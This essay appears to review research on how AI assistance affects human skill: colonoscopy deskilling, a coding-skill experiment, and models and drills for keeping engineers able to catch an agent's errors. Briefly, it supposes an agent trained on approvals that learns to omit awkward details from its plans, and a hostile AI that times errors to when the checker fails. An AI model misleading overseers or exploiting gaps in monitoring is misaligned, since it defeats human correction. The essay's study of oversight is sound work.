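Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that studies of this quality don't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Budzyń's team seems to agree. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a set of letters with the same title as their study, they called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

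Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had practiced for nearly 28 years on average, and they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

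### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors lose access to AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of five millimetres or more.

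| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, and the estimates are precise enough to make a decline as steep as the Polish one unlikely. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They also did better in the last phase, without AI, than in the first, but most of that gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase.

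The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian figures average over the whole last phase, so a short dip at its start could have been averaged out by the later examinations.

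Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial also ignored polyps under five millimetres, so it would not have detected the same problem if the Polish doctors were mostly missing small growths. For the less experienced doctors, almost a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some harm.

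Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady for three years after a hospital introduced AI. The same problem applies, because doctors can improve a good deal in three years.

Some evidence suggests that AI can even help people develop skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) that doctors who had trained with AI detection later performed better on quality measures when working independently. The study reviewed past records of only six doctors, so it is weak support for training everyone this way, but it counts against the assumption that beginners who learn with AI will always end up worse.

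### Learning a new tool with an assistant

The best experiment on skills that never form is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which was done with the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. All could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

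Developers who had used the assistant averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with about 67 per cent for the others. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the ability to find and explain errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. The developers who used the assistant did not finish the coding task significantly faster.

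Debugging may have suffered most because people using the assistant met fewer of the errors they would have learnt from. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of the errors came from the features of Trio that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison by question type in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result is worrying for oversight because debugging is one of the skills a person most needs when checking an agent's code.

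Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How the developers used the assistant | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
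| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

Developers who asked the assistant for explanations scored about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, or better. Those who handed their errors to the assistant scored lowest and took longest. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so extra effort seems to help only if it goes into understanding.

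However, developers chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or able to begin with. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the study shows that access lowered scores on average, but not that asking better questions would have raised them.

The experiment also measured learning over a single session of about an hour, with a quiz right afterwards. Nobody knows whether the gap would have grown or closed after months of work with Trio. The developers had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. The assistant was a chat program running GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less knowledge, because agents need less human participation, but they did not test this.

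In early trials on the study's first recruitment platform, 35 per cent of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25 per cent still did.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI weakens the knowledge needed to check it, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system improves, its operators practise less and become less prepared for the rare failures they must still handle.

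Their argument about AI agents is roughly that shortcuts weaken users' ability to look for evidence and question assumptions. Users who can't keep up with an agent fall back on assuming, for example, that it will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Each shortcut removes a chance to practise those abilities, which may never develop on unfamiliar tasks. Even experienced developers over-rely on agents when they work outside their speciality, for instance in a new programming language.

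Mitchell and colleagues add that tired overseers could make the agents worse. If developers train a model on its users' approvals, and users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model learns to write smooth plans that leave out awkward details. Later overseers then see fewer details that might prompt questions. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened to any particular model.

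The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learnt to judge results from search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still going on. It also expresses doubt that people can adapt as fast as the technology changes. Having to authorise actions during the work makes oversight harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

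Margondai and colleagues read much of the same evidence more sceptically. Both papers cite an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided, while researchers recorded their brain activity. The people who used the model had the lowest brain connectivity, and 83 per cent of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as initial evidence of a cognitive cost. Margondai and colleagues call it suggestive at most, because the study was small and a published comment has documented problems with its analysis.

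Margondai and colleagues also compare the recent findings with evidence on earlier technologies. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked everyday use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues say AI could be different because it takes over composing arguments as well as storing information and calculating, but they regard this as a hypothesis.

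The older research makes a general decline in thinking less likely, but it is weak evidence about overseers. Any link between computer use and mental health in older people may exist because healthier people are more willing to use computers. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while someone who approves an agent's plan may decide very little. Casner's pilots could have been in excellent mental health and still unable to navigate without the computer.

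The evidence doesn't fully support Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, because no study they cite follows people overseeing agents for months and tests them before and after. Casner's results suggest that the effect on knowledge depends a lot on how people oversee. Someone who approves prompts all day gets no practice in diagnosis, while the fly researchers who retraced an agent's steps to see how it had reached its figures were practising the skill they needed.

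### Which knowledge seems most fragile

Well-learnt control skills appear to last longest, but even they weaken without practice. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń's team cites a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. Overseers of AI have few such skills, because their work is nearly all mental. The mental skills of Mengelkoch's pilots declined within four months.

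The ability to keep track of a long task and know what comes next is probably the easiest knowledge to lose. Without the computer, pilots still operated each piece of equipment correctly, but they lost track of where they were in the task. AI agents do this tracking when they plan a repair and carry it out. An engineer who takes over halfway may know every command but not which programs the agent has already restarted.

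Diagnosis comes close behind, especially the habit of checking a suspicious reading against another source. Experienced people may stop practising it, and newcomers who let an AI assistant fix their errors may never learn it. Rehearsing familiar faults doesn't seem to preserve the skill.

Engineers may also forget steps they rarely use, such as the command that stops an agent. Because the command is short and easy to learn, they may be taught it only once. Recalling the steps of a procedure was among the skills that faded in the 1971 study, so an engineer who last used the command a year ago may not recall it within 15 seconds.

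The evidence on noticing problems is mixed. Casner's pilots reported 47 of the 48 instrument faults, but they were being studied in a simulator and had good reason to expect trouble. The Polish doctors may have overlooked small growths on ordinary working days, when they had no warning that a particular patient had one. In both settings, people must also respond correctly once they notice a problem. An airline that tested only whether pilots noticed a fault would have passed nearly all of Casner's group, including the five who left their altitude without checking another altimeter.

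## How much unaided skill should an organisation keep, and how can it test it?

A company that wants its engineers to keep these skills has to accept that they will get less work done while practising, because tracing faults by hand is slower than leaving them to an agent. Nobody has measured how much practice is enough for people who oversee AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a mathematical model for deciding how much practice to provide and a way to measure the quantities in it.

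### How human skill and an automated checker combine

The model concerns reviewers who look for one specified kind of error, such as a database change that breaks another program. An automated checker helps them, but it sometimes fails.

We can model a reviewer as someone who scores each change by how suspicious it looks and objects to any that score above a cutoff. Faulty changes score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so the reviewer misses some faulty changes and objects to some sound ones. Lowering the cutoff catches more faulty changes but also causes more false alarms.

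The quantity d′ ("d prime") measures how far apart the two sets of scores are, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing, while one with a d′ of 3 who objects to 5 per cent of sound changes catches about 91 per cent of the faulty ones.

Gan and Gan assume that people and the checker supply separate evidence, which adds up in the square of d′:

d′² = baseline + K + G

The baseline is what people can detect without special training, which is 0.25 in the illustration. K is the reviewers' skill at this task, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails.

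The central condition of the model is that a better checker lowers the value of human skill while the checker works. The formula gives these detection rates when K rises from 1 to 2 and false alarms stay at 5 per cent:

| Checker | Errors detected, K = 1 | Errors detected, K = 2 | Gain from extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (G = 0) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
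| Strong (G = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

Beside the strong checker, the extra skill catches about two more errors in every 1,000, because hardly any are left to catch. In symbols, if m is the share of errors missed while the checker works, the condition is

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

Extra skill always lowers m, and the inequality means that it lowers m by less when G is larger.

The condition can fail when reviewers who must keep false alarms below about 2.3 per cent miss more than half of the errors. A better checker can then make skill more valuable. Some tools also produce output that only an expert can interpret. The formula overstates what people and a checker achieve together if both tend to miss the same errors, as two language models often do.

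### What happens when the checker fails

Skill also fades. In the model, a share q of it survives from one period to the next, and practice and training add to what remains:

next period's K = q × K + new practice and training

Gan and Gan set q at 0.85 and let an organisation choose how much practice and training to provide. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and minimises the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors. The illustration compares three organisations that differ only in their checker, each after a long time without a failure.

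| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill kept (K) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

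These figures come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Real skill may fade faster, more slowly or hardly at all. Studies of colonoscopy and piloting suggest that unaided performance can weaken, but they don't show that organisations cut practice for the reason in the model.

The organisation with the best checker has good reason to hold K at only 0.48. Doing so takes 0.07 units of new practice and training every period, while holding K at 5.12 takes about 0.77. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0 per cent. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other. The danger is greatest at the start of a failure, because the organisation starts rebuilding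 its skill straight away.

Those averages assume that errors arrive at a constant rate. But a bad software update could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. A hostile person or AI system could also wait until the checker fails to introduce errors, when 78.5 per cent of them would get through.

Organisations that don't bear the full harm of their errors keep even less skill. With the middle checker, if the organisation bears only 30 per cent of the harm, K falls from 2.46 to 0.57 and detection at the first failure falls from 50 to 23 per cent.

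### How large a reserve to hold

An organisation can set a minimum level of unaided skill, so that its reviewers detect at least a chosen share of errors whenever the checker fails. This avoids having to estimate how often the checker fails, which few organisations have enough history to know. But reviewers need to start above the minimum, because their skill fades in the time training takes to work.

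In Gan and Gan's example, the minimum is K = 1 and 10 per cent of skill fades each period. Training that begins when the checker fails first helps four periods later, so the existing reviewers have to cover the decision due at once and the next three. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and is below the minimum for three of the four decisions. To have 1 left after three losses, it needs

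K × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≥ 1

K ≥ 1 / 0.729 = 1.372

In general, if training takes L periods to work, the team needs the minimum divided by q^(L − 1). With the same delay and the 15 per cent loss from the three-organisation comparison, the team would need 63 per cent more than the minimum, rather than 37 per cent more.

The effect on detection is moderate. Reviewers without a checker need a K of 2.46 to detect half of the errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If they started at that level and lost 10 per cent of their K each period, they would detect about 41 per cent of errors by the fourth decision. Starting at 3.37 would keep them at half or better through the fourth decision.

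A smaller reserve is enough if trainees are already due to finish, or if checking by hand during the failure keeps reviewers in practice. An organisation may need no reserve if it can hold back risky work until the checker returns. Freezing the agent's routine database changes for a day would probably cost the online shop less than keeping a whole team in training, but the shop couldn't hold back an urgent repair to the payment service.

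Where an organisation needs a reserve of unaided skill, it may be able to afford one. In the illustration, a 50 per cent minimum raises costs by about 15 per cent for the organisation with the best checker, and the other two organisations already meet the minimum.

Reviewers can also object more readily while the checker is down. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound changes instead of 5, its detection rate at the first failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, with no extra skill. Without the checker, its d′ is the square root of 0.25 + 0.48, or about 0.85, so the average faulty change lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the average sound change. A cutoff that stops 5 per cent of sound changes lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average sound change, and most faulty changes fall below it. At 20 per cent, the cutoff drops to 0.84,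 so about half of the faulty changes lie above it.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. The strict cutoff catches about 11 of them and stops 48 sound changes, while the looser one catches 25 and stops 190 sound changes. The looser cutoff therefore adds about ten false alarms for each extra error it catches. That may be acceptable for changes nobody can reverse, but probably not for changes that anyone can undo in a minute.

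### Rules that require practice

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation take a cruder approach and measure how much people practise. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before working independently again.

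Airline pilots come under a different part of the code, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, which requires three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A suitable simulator counts. A pilot who lapses has to make three more of each under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The *Flying* magazine article *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights.

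These rules are easy to enforce, but they don't measure skill. The NRC treats operators as actively performing the job if they hold a shift position that requires a licence, so a quiet quarter counts as much as an eventful one. The yearly practical test and a separate requirement to practise certain abnormal events every year partly make up for this. The pilots' rule doesn't specify how much of a take-off or landing a pilot must fly by hand.

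Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite research on 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total experience did. But people need to practise the skill they would need in a failure.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, assessed 30 airline pilots in a simulator on five basic manoeuvres, without a briefing or automation. On a five-point scale, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's certificate, their average grades ranged from below 2.4 to 3.2. Pilots of smaller jets may make 12 to 15 landings in the same stretch of work as pilots of large jets make two, but the two groups' grades showed no significant difference. Ordinary landings probably gave both groups little practice at flying on basic instruments alone.

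Gillen's grades can't show a decline in the pilots' skills, because there was no earlier test to compare them with. The later study by Casner and colleagues has the same limitation, and its results for control skills were less harsh. But Gillen's pilots clearly overrated themselves. All 30 agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and an abandoned landing using only the basic instruments. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its overseers' own judgement of whether they could cope without AI.

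A regulator also has to find out whether people practise. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it didn't know whether its advice had changed anything.

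The same audit found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, although the FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 per cent of flight time. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to assess a pilot's monitoring other than by listening for spoken call-outs.

A software company is better placed, because its systems can record who diagnosed each fault and when they opened the agent's answer. It could require every on-call engineer to trace two faults a month before looking at the agent's diagnosis. Two is a guess, and the company should adjust it when it sees how the engineers perform without AI.

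### Rehearsed and unrehearsed emergencies

Drills can give a company false confidence if everyone knows what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on emergencies presented both as they had practised them in training and in ways they hadn't met before. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the events as a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off.

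According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's account, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of the emergencies but frequently struggled or made critical errors with the unfamiliar ones. The same pilots faced both, so differences in ability between groups can't explain the result. It is harder to tell how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar details. Geven thinks people have to learn to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take. Casner advises trainers to vary their drills and sometimes take people by surprise.

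An unannounced drill also captures the effect of being startled. Diarra and colleagues report that a sudden, intense event such as a loud noise can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. An engineer woken by an alarm, with two minutes to stop a database change, could lose up to half of that time. An engineer who knew about the drill in advance probably wouldn't lose that time.

Doing well in a drill doesn't guarantee that people will use what they learnt. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, describe a course that taught pilots a three-step technique for recovering from a startle. An evaluation with 19 pilots showed benefits, but at a follow-up few had used the technique when something unexpected happened at work. They also caution that a good result in one scenario may not carry over to another, and that there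 is no standard measure of pilots' resilience. They still recommend staged scenarios, so that pilots don't first discover during a dangerous flight that they can't cope.

### A test for AI overseers

An organisation could use these findings to design its own test. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in otherwise verified work and scoring false alarms as well as misses. The pilot studies support testing people without notice. Nobody has yet tried the whole design on AI overseers, so the details are a proposal.

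The online shop would start by naming the errors it must not miss, such as changes that break refunds or that nobody can undo. It would then collect 100 of the agent's past changes that people have checked thoroughly, and plant an error in 20 of them. The agent's summary should stay as fluent and confident as usual, since a real error might come with one like it. The engineers must not have seen the changes before. The test should run on a copy of the database, and the software should discard every test change after the review so that none reaches customers.

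During the test, the engineers work without the agent's explanations, the chat assistant or the automated checker. They can use what they would still have in a real failure, such as the database's log and a runbook saved on the laptop. A second set of cases, reviewed with the usual AI help, shows how much that help adds.

Engineers should know that tests happen but not when. The test changes arrive among ordinary ones, and one manager knows the schedule and can call off the test if a real incident begins. If a fifth of the changes in a single afternoon are faulty, people will soon realise they are being tested, so the company should spread the cases out. At one planted error in every 50 changes, testing someone on 20 errors would take 1,000 changes, which could mean several months of work.

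The test's time limit should match the real task. If an engineer normally has 10 minutes to review a change, a correct objection after 15 minutes counts as a miss. The company should also record what the engineer does after objecting, because people can notice a fault and still respond badly.

The stop command needs a separate drill. At an unannounced moment, an agent on a practice system begins a harmful change, and the on-call engineer has two minutes to stop it without looking anything up. The company should vary the warning signs each time so engineers don't just learn to recognise the drill.

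Here are invented results for two engineers, each of whom reviewed 100 changes without AI:

| | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| False alarms on sound changes | 8 of 80 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.42 |

Emil catches more errors, but he also objects to far more sound changes. An engineer who rejected every change would catch all 20 errors but be useless as a reviewer. The d′ score corrects for this tendency to object. The company converts the share of errors caught and the share of sound changes objected to into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Dana's 70 per cent becomes 0.524 and her 10 per cent becomes −1.282, so her d′ is 1.806. To get K, the company squares d′ and subtracts the squared d′ of people without the training.

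The company can score the automated checker on the same cases to find G. If engineers who use the checker do worse than the formula predicts, they may be missing the same errors as the checker or deferring to it too much. Gan and Gan add that retesting the checker on current work can reveal that it has stopped catching errors.

The results cover only the kinds of error that the company thought to plant. If it never plants a change that leaks customers' addresses, a good score is no evidence that engineers would catch one.

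### How few trials are too few?

Dana's better d′ could easily be luck. The gap between the two engineers is 0.39, and with this many cases the margin of error is about 1.0 either way. Dana's detection rate of 70 per cent is consistent with a true rate from 48 to 85 per cent.

A test with only a few planted errors is nearly useless for judging one person. An engineer who catches half of all errors on average has a 19 per cent chance of catching at least four out of five. Even five out of five is consistent with a true rate of 55 per cent. To be reasonably sure that someone catches at least 90 per cent, the company would need to see 29 catches in a row, because a person who catches exactly 90 per cent would do so only about one time in 20. A single drill is also weak evidence that an engineer remembers the stop command, since one who forgets it half the time still has a 50 per cent chance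 of passing.

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, or a margin of roughly half a point either way. That is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who find half of the errors from those who find 90 per cent, but not to detect the skill lost in a single period of the model. Using 400 sound cases cuts the standard error to 0.16, and sound cases are easier to prepare because nobody has to invent an error.

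Most companies will therefore learn more about a team than about any one engineer. If ten engineers each review 20 different planted errors and together catch 140 of the 200, the team's rate is 70 per cent, give or take about six points. The company can compare that rate with its minimum and repeat the test a year later, but the results would not give it good grounds for taking Emil off the rota.

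A single failed drill can be very useful, even though it leaves the failure rate almost unknown. If an engineer finds that the stop command doesn't work from a home connection, the company can fix it the next morning.
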